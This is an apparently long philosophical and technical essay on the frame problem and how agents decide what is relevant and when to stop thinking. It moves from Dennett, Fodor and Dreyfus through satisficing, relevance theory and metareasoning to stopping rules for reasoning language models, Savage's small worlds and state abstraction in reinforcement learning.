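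Better knowledge of the world would not save these robots either. Dennett asks us to imagine that R1D1 has the right probability for every effect of its action that it could detect. It is 78.64% sure that the wheels will make a noise, 99.9996% sure that there will be no live elephants in the room, and 99.7% sure that the bomb will stay on the wagon. The robot still has to find the prediction about the bomb among all the others before the bomb explodes.

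Dennett thinks people face the same task whenever they make a midnight snack, though they rarely notice it. To make his own, he has to know that the beer is no longer in the bottle once it is in the glass, that he can't spread mayonnaise with a hand that is holding the jar, that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives, and that opening the fridge won't cause a nuclear explosion. He would act differently if someone told him the turkey was poisoned, so what he knows about turkey must be able to influence him. But he can't go through everything he knows. He needs a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows" and uses a well-chosen part of the rest.

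Dennett borrows a puzzle from McCarthy to show how much people leave unexamined. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the missionaries must never be outnumbered on either bank. Somebody suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. You object that the puzzle mentions no bridge, and he replies that it doesn't rule one out. After you exclude bridges he proposes a helicopter, and when you give him the answer he complains that the boat might leak. You could deal with each suggestion as it comes, but you couldn't have listed them all beforehand. People normally assume that other things are equal, and Dennett argues that this assumption is useful only because nobody has to say what the other things are.

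### Fodor's argument

Jerry Fodor thought the frame problem showed something about the limits of cognitive science. His argument begins with a contrast between perceiving and thinking. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1985) gives the example of an old friend who you are certain would never poke you in the eye. If he jabs a finger close to your eye, you blink anyway, because the reflex has no access to what you know about his character. Much of perception works the same way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after you have measured them.

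Fodor describes processes like these as encapsulated, meaning that they can draw on only a limited part of what the agent knows. An encapsulated process hardly has a problem of relevance, since the way the mind is built has already excluded most of the information, but this restriction also causes occasional illusions. Deciding what to believe about the world, by contrast, can draw on anything the agent knows. Fodor likens it to scientific discovery, where evidence can come from anywhere.

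His argument against a computational account of such thinking runs roughly as follows:

1. Fixing beliefs is isotropic, which means that any belief may turn out to bear on any other.
2. How a belief bears on a question depends on the agent's other beliefs, and in the extreme case on all of them.
3. A computation responds only to local properties of the symbols it works on, such as their form and arrangement.
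4. It could therefore take proper account of relevance only by going through the whole system of beliefs, which would take far too long.
5. People settle what to believe quickly and fairly well, so their central thinking is probably not computation of this kind.

Almost any two facts can be connected by suitable further beliefs. For example, a doctor may see that a patient's parrot is relevant to his cough only after remembering that parrots can carry a bacterium that causes pneumonia. Fodor's favourite case is analogy, where someone solves a problem in one field with an idea from another that had seemed irrelevant to it.

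Suppose you learn that a bridge is closed. This ruins a plan to drive into town but doesn't affect a plan to take the ferry. Whether the belief matters depends on the rest of the plan. In *Yes, it does*, a reply to Fodor, Schneider (2007) calls such features of a belief "global properties" because they depend on the larger set of thoughts to which it belongs. The sentence "the bridge is closed" has the same form whichever plan you have. If a computer's operations depend only on the form of sentences, it isn't obvious how they could detect this difference without also taking in the plan, and perhaps whatever else bears on the plan.

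Fodor concluded that cognitive science could hope to explain encapsulated processes such as vision, but that nobody had much idea how to explain thinking. He was criticizing a particular theory of the human mind, so his conclusion is narrower than the claim by later researchers that no algorithm could find what is relevant.

### When to stop, and what to count

Fodor also called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", after Shakespeare's prince, who thinks at length and puts off acting. When the robot removes a tea-cup from a cupboard, it must update its record of where the cup is, and of where the spoon is if there was one in the cup. The temperature of the room and the position of the tea-pot haven't changed. To be certain that it has finished updating, the robot would have to know that none of its remaining beliefs needs revising, and it can't know that without checking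 them.

Fodor invented the fridgeon to challenge the idea that, because most things stay the same when somebody acts, a robot can deal with the obvious changes and take a chance on the rest. A particle is a fridgeon at a given moment if and only if Fodor's fridge is switched on at that moment. When he turns the fridge off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so if that counts as a change, his action changes something about everything.

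The example is not a problem for logic, because one sentence can describe what happens to all the fridgeons. But it shows that "most things stay the same" is true only if one counts the right properties. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had made a similar point about learning from experience. He defined "grue" to apply only to green things before some future date and only to blue things after it. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but people expect emeralds examined after that date to be green, not grue. Sperber and Wilson list several of Fodor's descriptions of the frame problem, including the problem of separating "kooky facts" from those a computation needs.

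A designer can solve the problem of fridgeons by leaving the word out of the robot's vocabulary, but the designer has then made part of the selection that the robot was meant to make. Likewise, the count of 99,500 frame axioms depends on someone having already chosen 1,000 properties worth tracking.

### Dreyfus's regress

If relevance depends on the context, a designer might give the tea-cup robot one set of rules for making tea and another for cleaning the cupboard. The robot then has to recognise which context it is in. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, argued that this leads to "a regress of contexts".

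Suppose the robot sees a bucket on the kitchen floor. The bucket is a good sign that somebody is cleaning, unless it is there to catch water from a leaking roof. To tell which, the robot must know whether it has been raining and whether the ceiling is sound, and it must also know that these are the facts to check. A rule could specify those facts, but it would apply only in some wider context. The robot would have to recognise that context from further features, and which features are relevant would itself depend on the context.

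A designer may reasonably expect the regress to stop somewhere, perhaps at a few cues that trigger a response without further interpretation, as smoke triggers a smoke alarm. The designer could accept occasional false alarms. Minsky and Roger Schank took roughly this approach with stereotyped descriptions of familiar situations, which they called frames and scripts. A restaurant script includes a menu and a bill but leaves out irrelevant details such as the ceiling. Dennett grants that such systems do well when events follow the script or vary from it in ways the designers anticipated. Otherwise, he says, they behave like insects following an instinct that no longer makes sense, until a designer adds another provision. People use stereotypes too, but they can usually fall back on some understanding of what is going on.

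Dreyfus added that classical AI had succeeded only where designers could fix the possibly relevant facts in advance, as in chess. This is still a fair description of the rule-based programs he was criticising, but no longer of AI in general. Language models deal with a very wide range of subjects without hand-written rules for each, though only testing can establish how reliably they pick out relevant information.

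Dreyfus thought the regress arises only for an agent that first represents the world as neutral facts and then works out their significance. A cook reaching for a pan doesn't first register a metal disc and then infer that it is useful. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler 2008) attributes the frame problem partly to the assumption that representations guide intelligent behaviour. Some of Rodney Brooks's robots responded directly to their surroundings instead of using the usual stored description of the world, but Dreyfus thought they "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they responded only to a few fixed features. He preferred Walter Freeman's brain research. On Dreyfus's reading, past experience leaves the brain with a repertoire of stable patterns of activity, new stimulation causes it to settle into one of them, and that pattern is already a readiness to respond in some way.

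This account is plausible for skilled, familiar activity, but less helpful when a situation is new and the agent has to stop and think. Dreyfus said that our familiarity with the world lets us step back and figure out what is relevant, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, he did not explain how we figure it out.

### Letting sleeping dogs lie

Drew McDermott called the practical reply to Hamlet's problem the "sleeping dog" strategy. After an action, the robot updates the records that the action plainly affects and leaves the rest alone without checking them. When it takes out the tea-cup, it changes the location of the cup and the contents of the cupboard but doesn't check the spoons. Most symbolic AI programs use a similar strategy, which makes the computation needed for an update depend on how much has changed, regardless of the size of the robot's memory.

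If there was a spoon in the cup, the robot now has a false belief about it, which probably does no harm when the robot is making tea. But R1 followed much the same strategy and left a bomb undisturbed. The strategy lets an agent avoid checking everything, but the agent still needs a way to know which side effects to check.

Another reply, to the claim that a process open to all of an agent's beliefs would be hopelessly slow, draws on internet search engines. Given the words "banana" and "mandolin", a search engine finds the pages that contain both, among billions, in a fraction of a second. It doesn't have to read through the pages at that point because it has already built an index of them. This seems to be a good answer to step 4 of Fodor's argument. A process can have access to everything without examining everything, and memory may well work in a similar way.

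An index would let the doctor recall at once everything she knows about parrots and pneumonia, but only after she had thought to look up those two words. She needed a reason to think of parrots when a man came in with a cough. An index can supply that reason if experience has already linked parrots with coughs, but it can't supply a link that nobody has yet made.

### How well people really do

Fodor's argument also depends on how good people are at finding what is relevant. McDermott replied that they often miss things, as beginners at chess regularly do. Dennett agrees that intelligent people overlook large flaws in their plans that seem obvious afterwards. For example, someone may think through every stage of moving a piano and still get it stuck at a turn in the stairs. Dennett suggests that we avoid worse trouble more by remembering other people's blunders and checking our progress as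 we go than by planning well.

In *So how does the mind work*, the psychologist Steven Pinker objects that Fodor's comparison of everyday thinking with science credits ordinary thinkers with what scientists have achieved together over millennia. The history of medicine supports Pinker. Unwashed hands had always been relevant to childbed fever, but doctors did not begin to accept this until the nineteenth century, after many women had died. Science shows that anything may be relevant to anything, but not that one person can find the connection quickly. *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference* (2016) nevertheless defends the view that everyday thinking is like scientific inference, though not in exactly the way Fodor believed.

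If people are this fallible, a theory of thought needn't explain how they consult all their beliefs, because they don't, as Sperber and Wilson's example of dinner for Granny illustrates. Fodor's question of where to draw the boundary between the beliefs an agent consults and those it ignores is still open, and the Stanford Encyclopedia also cites a 2013 paper by Chow on this point. An agent that always considered ten of its beliefs, chosen at random, would never run out of time, but it would be useless, and people do far better than that.

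We therefore need to explain both how an agent keeps the amount of thinking manageable and how the little it considers comes to include much of what matters. The sleeping-dog strategy and fast indexing largely explain how thinking stays manageable. But how well they pick out what matters depends on what designers or experience have already built into them.

Samuels (2010), in *Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance*, also separates several problems that critics of computational theories tend to conflate. Some are worrying only if one greatly overestimates what people can do, for example by supposing that they reliably find everything relevant in their own memories, and others only if one attributes commitments to the computational theory that it doesn't have. Samuels argues that the remaining problems are hard research questions that any theory of the mind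 must answer, whether or not it treats thinking as computation. He seems right about Fodor's argument. Fodor's premises don't support an objection to computation in particular, since a rival theory would also have to explain how the right belief comes to mind. But Samuels admits that theories of cognition have done poorly on those questions.

Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, gives a different reply that accepts much of what Fodor said about computation. She asks how one would program the rule that you shouldn't arrive empty-handed when a colleague invites you to dinner. The invitation may come by email or in conversation, in any number of wordings, and you could comply by bringing wine, flowers or a toy for your colleague's child. These cases share a meaning, but a computation responds only to form. Miracchi therefore denies that thinking is *identical* to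 computation, but allows that computation, together with a body and its surroundings, can give rise to it. She models this on the regulation of body temperature, in which several mechanisms jointly keep an animal warm enough but none of them is the regulation on its own.

Miracchi presents this as a better way to frame the research, but it doesn't yet tell an engineer what to build. Part of her case was that AI systems at the time were brittle and highly specialised. That part is weaker now, because systems trained on large amounts of text are much less specialised and can handle invitations in almost any wording.

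### A workspace shared by specialists

In 2005, Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars proposed a design meant to let any of an agent's beliefs bear on a choice without the agent having to check them all. Conscious Entities' *Global workspace beats frame problem* (2010), a blog post about their proposal, describes the puzzle they started from, which is that people can pick out what is relevant but nobody seemed able to give computers the same ability. R2D1 tried to identify what was relevant using one central process that considered each implication in turn. Shanahan and Baars divide that work among many specialised processes that run at the same time.

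They draw on Baars's global workspace theory, in which the specialists compete to place information in a shared space, and the winning information goes out to all of them. If the doctor's mind works like this, "cough" enters the workspace and every specialist receives it. Those concerned with the price of drugs or the colour of shirts don't respond. One that deals with infections from animals responds strongly, and "does he keep birds?" enters the workspace next. That in turn may activate specialists that did not respond to the cough. The workspace holds one thing at a time, so the doctor's train of thought is a single sequence, but at each step a very large part of what she knows has had a chance to contribute.

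This design answers Fodor's claim about access better than an index does, because nobody has to decide beforehand where to search. It also shows how information from distant fields could be combined, as in an analogy. But each specialist must still detect, from its own small store of information, when it has something worth contributing. If the specialist on animal infections responds to every cough, the doctor will waste time asking patients about parrots. If it responds too weakly, a stronger response from another specialist will keep it out of the workspace even when it is right. The design needs some way to set the strength of these responses, and a specialist with information only about birds has little basis for estimating how much its question matters to this patient.

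## Weighing what thinking may gain against what it costs

An agent can decide how much attention to give a question by comparing the possible benefit of an answer with the effort of finding it. It then stops searching when looking further isn't worth the effort, even if it hasn't found everything relevant. This proposal suits an agent that can't check everything, but it needs an account of how the agent can estimate the benefit of a thought before having it.

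### A price that is good enough

The proposal goes back to Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economists at the time assumed an "economic man" who knew nearly everything that bore on his choices, had stable preferences, and could calculate which option would satisfy them best. Simon saw no evidence that anyone performs such calculations when a choice is at all complex. He wanted a theory that fitted the information and computing power people have, which he later called bounded rationality. It treats an agent's mental limits as part of the problem the agent has to solve.

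Simon's best-known suggestion was to look for a satisfactory option instead of the best one. A man selling his house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. He would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but buyers often come one at a time, and he has to accept or reject each offer before he hears the next. Simon called the seller's minimum an aspiration level, and people now call the strategy satisficing.

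Satisficing can save a great deal of thought. Eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about 10<sup>24</sup> variations. Simon looked only for moves that led to clearly won positions, which cut this to fewer than 100 in each of the two positions he tried. A player who finds such a move can stop searching, because more information could not improve on a win.

The seller doesn't have to estimate the cost of further searching, but a good aspiration level already reflects such an estimate. Suppose every offer is equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, rejected buyers never return, and waiting for another offer costs $1,250. The seller should hold out for the price at which the average gain from one more offer equals the cost of waiting for it. That price is $15,000, since half of all offers beat it, by $2,500 on average, which makes the average gain $1,250.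 If waiting costs only $200, he should hold out for $18,000. A seller who sets his minimum badly will sell too soon or wait too long. Simon discussed in an appendix how to set it. But in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) judge that his work described real agents well without leading to a general theory of how a limited agent should decide.

### Effect and effort

Sperber and Wilson count information as more relevant to you the more it leads you to form or revise beliefs (its "cognitive effect"), and less relevant the more mental effort it takes to process. This differs from decision relevance, since news of a cousin's wedding may change many of your beliefs without changing anything you do.

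In a lottery with prizes of $10, $500 and $1,000, "You have won $500" is more relevant to a ticket-holder than "You have won $10, $500 or $1,000", because it implies everything in the vaguer message, adds the amount, and is no harder to understand. It is also more relevant than a riddle about the square root of 2207, which takes more work to understand.

The definition doesn't settle whether the vague message or the riddle is more relevant. You can work out the amount from the riddle, but the vague message is easier to understand. To rank them, you would need to know how much effort an extra effect is worth. Sperber and Wilson speak of maximising the ratio of expected effect to effort, but they give no units for either and don't think the mind needs to calculate them.

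Taking effort into account explains why it was reasonable to choose osso bucco for Granny after remembering only a few facts about her tastes. If being rational meant using all the relevant evidence available, you would have to search libraries and other people's memories as well as your own. You might well ask Grandpa whether she has already had veal this week, but you wouldn't question everyone who has ever eaten with her. Someone who tried to collect all the evidence before forming each belief would form very few beliefs, and some of them would still be false.

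Sperber and Wilson also reply to Fodor's fridgeons. Learning that his fridge is on seems to have an enormous cognitive effect, because you could infer something about every particle there is. But nothing further follows from any of these conclusions, so they aren't worth the effort. If you learn that some food is refrigerated, you can infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and those facts have further consequences. Sperber and Wilson concede that an idea can have many consequences without being true, and give astrology as an example. They rely on evolution to favour minds whose theories are roughly true, since those are the ones that help an organism control its surroundings.

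### Pricing a single thought

Standard decision theory has no place for the cost of thinking, because it assumes that an agent already knows everything that follows from what she knows. In a 1967 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes, Savage imagines someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than the prize. Savage suspected but couldn't prove that changing the theory to allow for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox.

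Computer scientists have mostly gone ahead anyway, by treating the result of a calculation as something the agent hasn't yet observed. I. J. Good, whose theorem showed why free information should help, used the name "type II rationality" for maximising expected utility while accounting for the time and effort that deliberation takes. Around 1990 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about which reasoning to do and when to stop. *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) is their main account of the theory.

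In their theory, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the computation. If the agent will choose as soon as the computation *c* is finished, and *r* stands for its possible results, this is

$$VOC(c)=\sum_r P(r)\,\max_a EU(a\mid r)\;-\;\max_a EU(a)\;-\;\text{cost}(c)$$

The first two terms are the value of information, but *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains that this information comes from thinking instead of from the outside world.

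Suppose a woman is choosing between a walking holiday, which she values at 10, and a week on an island, which she values at 8. She knows the ferry times and her days off, but she hasn't worked out whether they fit together. The island is worth 12 to her if they do and 4 if they don't, and she thinks these equally likely. If she works it out, she will switch to the island and get 12 if the times fit, or go walking and get 10 if they don't. That averages to 11, which is 1 more than she would get by choosing the walking holiday without working it out. If the effort is equivalent to losing 0.5, the computation has a net value of 0.5 and she should do it.

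She could also think about whether the island will be warm enough to leave her coat at home, which would change the island's value to 9 or 7. She would go walking either way, so thinking about this gains nothing and she should skip it however little effort it takes. She should begin with the computation that has the highest value, and stop thinking and choose when no computation has a positive value.

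The value of examining one option can depend on another option, even if the examination reveals nothing about that other option. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) give an example with three options. A risky one is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, a safer one is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the third has a known value. Finding out the true worth of either uncertain option reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2.

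If the known option is worth 0, the agent should examine the risky option first. Examining only the safer one would be pointless, because even at 0.25 it would be her best choice. If the known option is worth 1, she should begin with the safer one, because a result of 0.25 would make her switch to the known option. So an agent can't give each topic a fixed score for how much thought it deserves and then work down the list. This is a problem for the shared workspace that Shanahan and Baars proposed, because a specialised process with information about only one option could not calculate how strongly to compete.

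### Thoughts that pay only together

The formula above assumes that the agent will choose after a single computation. Russell and Wefald's full definition also counts what she could gain by thinking further, but that is usually far too much to calculate, so programs often use the one-step version. A program that does so can dismiss a computation that would change its choice only in combination with others, just as someone who checks medical signs one at a time can dismiss a sign that would change the treatment only alongside another.

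Suppose the woman could think about the island's food and about its beaches. Each thought costs 0.1 and is equally likely to raise or lower the island's value by 1.5. After either thought alone, the island is worth 9.5 or 6.5, still less than 10, so the one-step rule gives each thought a value of −0.1 and she goes walking. But she could think about the food first and go on to the beaches only if the food looks good. Both would look good a quarter of the time, and the island would then be worth 11. On average, this plan gains 0.25 and costs 0.15, so it is worth following.

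The one-step rule can stop too early but never too late. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever it would continue computing, the best possible policy would too. They compared several rules on a problem with 25 options, where the agent could simulate how any option might turn out but incurred a penalty for each simulation. As the penalty shrank, the one-step rule soon stopped improving, because no single simulation could change its choice. A rule that looked any number of steps ahead, but at only one option at a time, did much better. That rule would find the plan for the island's food and beaches. It could still miss a pair of thoughts about two different options, such as one that slightly lowers the value of walking and one that slightly raises the value of the island.

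Even the one-step version can be useful, although Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, call its central assumption "untenable in general". Their program for the board game Othello used that assumption to choose which lines of play to explore, and it soundly beat a standard search while examining far fewer positions. Both programs judged positions in the same way, so the advantage came from better choices about what to explore. In Go on a small board, Hay and colleagues' program won up to 64% of its games against a strong conventional program.

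A rational agent may sometimes spend more on a decision than the decision is worth, but on average it won't. Hay and colleagues show that the agent's expected number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by what the agent gives up for each computation. Perfect information was worth 28 points to the doctor with the sore-throat patient, so if she gives up 2 points for each step of thought, she should expect to take at most 14 steps.

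In a particular case, she might rightly take many more steps. Suppose one treatment works half the time and another works either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with both rates equally likely. She simulates the second treatment twice, and it succeeds once and fails once. The two results cancel, so she knows no more than when she began. She can't recover the effort she has already used, so if thinking was worthwhile at the start, it is equally worthwhile now. Since this can happen repeatedly, there is no number of steps after which she should always stop, and someone who deliberates as long as Hamlet might be unlucky rather than irrational.

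### Thinking about how much to think

Estimating the value of a thought takes thought. If that effort must also be justified, the agent should first estimate whether the estimate is worth making, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian note that choosing the best computations is often harder than the original decision. An agent that tried to do so every time would be stuck like R2D1, the robot that sat still while it listed implications to ignore.

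A rough habit can therefore do better than an exact calculation. Suppose half the thoughts the woman planning her holiday could have are like the one about the ferry, half are like the one about the coat, and each costs 0.5. If she thinks every thought, her gains and losses cancel. If she first works out exactly which thoughts are worthwhile, which costs 0.3 each time, she loses an average of 0.05 per thought. If she follows a hunch that costs nothing and is right 80% of the time, she gains an average of 0.15.

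An agent that relies on hunches still needs a source of good ones. Russell and Subramanian propose that designers look for the best program instead of the best deliberation for each decision. They call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program its machine could run would do better on average in its surroundings. The agent doesn't have to justify each shortcut when it takes it, because the designer has already done the work of finding a good program, and that work serves every decision the program makes. They prove that such programs can be found for a simple class of machines, with an automated mail-sorter as their example. They also cite Dennett's discussion of how a philosophy department admits PhD students, and agree with him that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

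A program can also use experience to improve how it reasons. *Reflection and action under scarce resources*, by Eric Horvitz and colleagues (1989), suggested that a system analyse its past problem-solving while idle, so that it can judge quickly when time is short. The 2018 version of *Learning to Select Computations* presents a program that learns to estimate the value of further thought. It starts from the fact that this value lies between what one more step would gain and what perfect information would gain, both of which are easier to calculate.

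Psychologists have turned the same idea into a method for studying people, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020 and call resource-rational analysis. The researcher describes a problem that part of the mind has to solve, lists the strategies a brain could use and the time and effort each would take, works out which strategy best balances accuracy against that time and effort, and then compares that strategy with what people do. Some of people's errors may come from strategies that work well overall. This might explain what *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) describes as a paradox, that people disappoint psychologists with their errors but impress computer scientists with the range of problems they solve efficiently.

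The theory's weak point is the weight it gives to the effort of thinking. If people recall three similar cases before judging a risk, a researcher can choose a weight that makes three the best number, and if they recall ten, a lower weight will fit just as well. The theory makes a real prediction only when evidence other than the number of cases recalled fixes the weight, or when the researcher raises the stakes and predicts how much longer people will think.

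### Why the easiest thought might be a good one

Fodor objected that pointing to an agent's limits doesn't show where the boundary around the evidence should fall. Metareasoning does define an ideal boundary, which is the point where the next stretch of thinking would take more time and effort than its expected benefit justifies. But this doesn't yet explain how an agent finds the boundary, and the agent can only evaluate thoughts that have already occurred to it.

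Sperber and Wilson try to explain how the mind could pick out relevant information without calculating how relevant it is. When people can't predict what a piece of information will yield, they should attend to whatever is easiest to notice and interpret it using whatever comes most readily to mind. This works only if what is easy to notice or recall tends to be relevant, and they argue that evolution and learning have made it so. People attend more to moving objects than to still ones, to sudden noises than to constant ones, and to faces than to feet. Seeing a snake brings to mind what you know about snakes, because memory groups information that tends to be relevant at the same time.

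Several trains of thought compete for the mind's resources at any moment. One that keeps producing new conclusions gets more effort, and one that produces nothing for a short while loses it. A train of thought therefore ends when another becomes more rewarding, without anyone deciding how long it should last. In conversation, a speaker gives her listener reason to expect something worth the effort of understanding just by speaking.

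Chiappe and Kukla objected that one can always save Sperber and Wilson's theory by saying, after the fact, that memory must have stored the right things together. Sperber and Wilson replied that experiments can test which things people store together, for example by checking whether mentioning one speeds up recognition of another. That seems a fair answer. Appealing to evolution isn't circular either, because animals that ignored looming objects left fewer descendants, and this selection didn't require any prior knowledge of what was relevant.

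The explanation works best for the kinds of situation that shaped our attention and memory, and less well for the doctor who keeps thinking of last week's abscess. When thoughts compete, a train of thought that becomes useful only after several fruitless steps looks just like one that never becomes useful, so the mind tends to drop it, as the one-step rule does. Sperber and Wilson accept that their mechanism would let many useless thoughts continue and cut off some with great hidden potential, so anyone who relied on it would be very unlikely to make a scientific discovery. They think this is true of people. The theory thus explains much of our everyday success, but when a situation is new and the relevant fact is hard to call to mind, it mostly explains why we fail.

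### When a reasoning model should stop

The same question now matters commercially for reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token, a word or piece of a word, takes time and money to produce. Several papers from 2026 treat the length of the chain as a stopping problem. In *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026), the system has no fixed number of steps and stops when answering now is worth at least as much as taking another step and then continuing as well as possible. *OS-Pruner* (2026) adds a small program that reads a model's unfinished reasoning and estimates whether to go on. It shortened the output by 20–60% on mathematical problems, with a small loss of accuracy.

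Whether a model should keep thinking depends on how much this would raise its chance of a correct answer, and whether that gain justifies the extra tokens. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) point out in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* that many researchers instead train a program to predict whether a chain will end in a correct answer. Suppose two chains each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but the answer available now has a 75% chance of being right in the first and a 25% chance in the second. The model should stop in the first case and continue in the second, even though the prediction is the same for both.

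Another common measurement, accuracy among the chains still running at a given length, makes long reasoning look more harmful than it is. Chains on easier problems finish early, so the remaining chains are increasingly those on hard problems. In a small open model, this accuracy fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. When Zhou and colleagues followed the same chains over time, their accuracy rose by 8.5 points, but the loss of finished chains lowered the measured accuracy by 16.8 points.

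A model that keeps reasoning after it reaches the right answer sometimes loses it. The researchers took 379 points at which the model already had the right answer and let it continue four times from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and from 348 of these starting points the model never lost the answer. Every chain started out correct, so continuing could not raise accuracy, and the drop doesn't mean that longer reasoning is harmful overall.

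Further thought can also undo an intrusion error. At 90 of these points, the researchers inserted a sentence that called the earlier reasoning mistaken and gave a wrong answer. The model was right only 32% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 94% of the time when it could continue thinking, almost exactly as often as without the false hint. A rule that stopped the model right after the inserted sentence would usually have left it with a wrong answer.

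Better stopping would improve accuracy only slightly, at least in these models. Zhou and colleagues calculated that if someone who knew the right answers stopped each chain at its best moment, accuracy would rise by 1.8 points in the smaller of their two main models and 2.5 in the larger, with 39% fewer tokens. None of the practical rules they tested improved accuracy while using fewer tokens, and on the smaller model the rules that saved tokens lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 45.5 points. The tests covered fairly small models solving mathematical problems, and results might differ for larger models or less tidy questions.

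Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, are more optimistic. They found that in more than half of the correct solutions, the model kept writing after it first reached the correct answer. In one example, a model reached the answer in 500 tokens and wrote 452 more. They call the extra tokens redundant, but they judged this knowing the correct answer, which the model did not. Checking an answer can be worthwhile even when it turns out to be right, just as it was worth asking about the man's fever before knowing that he had one.

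Huang and colleagues got a more interesting result from a search that develops several chains at once and keeps those to which the model gives the highest average probability per token. On 100 mathematical problems, accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, and the chosen chains were about 30% shorter. They conclude that the models implicitly know when to stop. The experiment shows at least that the models could produce good short solutions and that their own probabilities helped to find them. But the search has to develop several chains to find one short one, so a shorter answer doesn't necessarily mean less computation. They therefore also trained models on the short chains that a related search found, and the trained models gave shorter and more accurate answers without searching. Russell and Subramanian recommended this solution, in which the demanding work of deciding how much to think happens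 once, before the agent meets the problem.

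## Small worlds: what is left out before the choice begins

An agent that judges perfectly how long to think can still choose badly if whoever set up the problem left out something relevant. The doctor's calculations about the man's sore throat all depended on a table with two options and two states. Savage called a simplified model like this a small world. The large world is the open-ended situation it simplifies, in which the man's throat might hurt for reasons nobody has listed.

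### Six eggs

Savage's example, from his 1954 book, concerns an omelet. Five good eggs are in a bowl, and you have to decide what to do with a sixth. You can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage's table has two states, one in which the sixth egg is good and one in which it is rotten. Eggs also differ in size, colour and which hen laid them, but the table leaves out these differences. He defined a state as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". The theory therefore takes relevance for granted, since somebody has to judge which aspects are relevant before the agent can assign probabilities to states.

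You can make a world smaller by lumping states together or by leaving some out. Suppose you have a dozen eggs, only one of them brown, and you care only about the brown one. "The brown egg is rotten" is a single state of your small world, but it covers 2,048 states of the whole dozen, because each of the other eleven eggs may be good or rotten. Lumping states together still keeps every possibility in the small world. Savage mainly had lumping in mind, though he also let people leave out states they regard as virtually impossible. The doctor's table does both, since its column for viruses lumps many infections together and it has no column for a fish bone.

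In Savage's theory, an agent makes a single decision, which is a plan for every contingency. He summed this up in the proverb "Look before you leap". In a large enough world, the agent would have to plan the rest of their life today. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and pointed out that nobody can plan even a picnic that way, so he meant his theory for problems small enough to think through completely.

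Savage could not give rules for telling which small worlds are good enough. He thought that choosing them was a matter of judgement and experience, on which people largely agree. One difficulty is that the outcomes in a small world aren't final. How good a six-egg omelet is, for example, depends on whether the guests are hungry and whether one of them is allergic to eggs, so its utility has to be an average over things the table omits. Savage also realised that a small world could satisfy all his axioms and still lead to probabilities that conflict with those of a larger one. He thought this unlikely in practice, but he had no workable test for it.

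### How many columns

The doctor's original table favoured the antibiotic by 72 to 70. Suppose she now remembers that one viral cause of a sore throat is glandular fever, and that the antibiotic she has in mind, amoxicillin, often gives people with glandular fever a rash. She divides the column for viruses in two. (The new figures are invented, like the old ones.)

| | Streptococcus (0.3) | Glandular fever (0.1) | Other virus (0.6) |
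|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic now | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Prescribing is now worth 30 + 2 + 36 = 68 and waiting is still worth 70, so she should wait, even though she has learned nothing new about this man. She might also divide the column for streptococcus, because one in thirty of these infections would lead to an abscess if untreated. If an abscess has a utility of −300 (her scale can go below zero, as Celsius does), waiting is worth only 67 and she should prescribe after all.

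The two-column table would have given the same answers if its entries had been right. The utility of giving amoxicillin to someone with a virus should have been about 54, the average over both kinds of virus, instead of 60. With that figure, prescribing is also worth 68 in the original table. But somebody has to consider the two kinds separately at least once to work out the average.

Merging two states is always harmless if one option beats the other by the same amount in both. Waiting beats prescribing by 40 points for an ordinary virus and by 80 for glandular fever, so the doctor can't safely merge the two unless she knows how common each is, even though waiting is better for both.

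### What a robot can ignore

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers in this field have worked out more exactly when a simplification is harmless. They call the simplification a state abstraction, which is a mapping that treats different situations as the same by ignoring some of their features. Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman brought the earlier definitions together in 2006, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* reviews five types. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a problem in which actions move the agent from state to state and earn rewards along the way.)

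A very small grid can show the main differences. A delivery robot starts in the middle of its bottom row, with enough battery for two moves.

```
office       wall      kitchen
left cell    start     right cell
```

The agent earns 10 points for delivering its parcel to the office and 2 for delivering it to the kitchen. Moving into the left cell loses 1 point because of a thick carpet, and no other move loses points. The best plan is to go left and then up, for a total of 9 points. Going right and then up earns only 2.

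Whether the ceiling light is on or off affects neither the rewards nor where each move takes the robot, so the robot can safely ignore it. Ignoring ten such on-off features cuts the number of situations the robot has to learn about by a factor of 1,024.

On some days the office gives the robot all 10 points on delivery, and on others it gives 4 on delivery and 6 an hour later. The rewards differ, but as long as the delay doesn't matter, every action is worth the same on both kinds of day. The robot can therefore ignore the difference and still plan and learn correctly, although its simplified model will be wrong about how many points it will have by noon.

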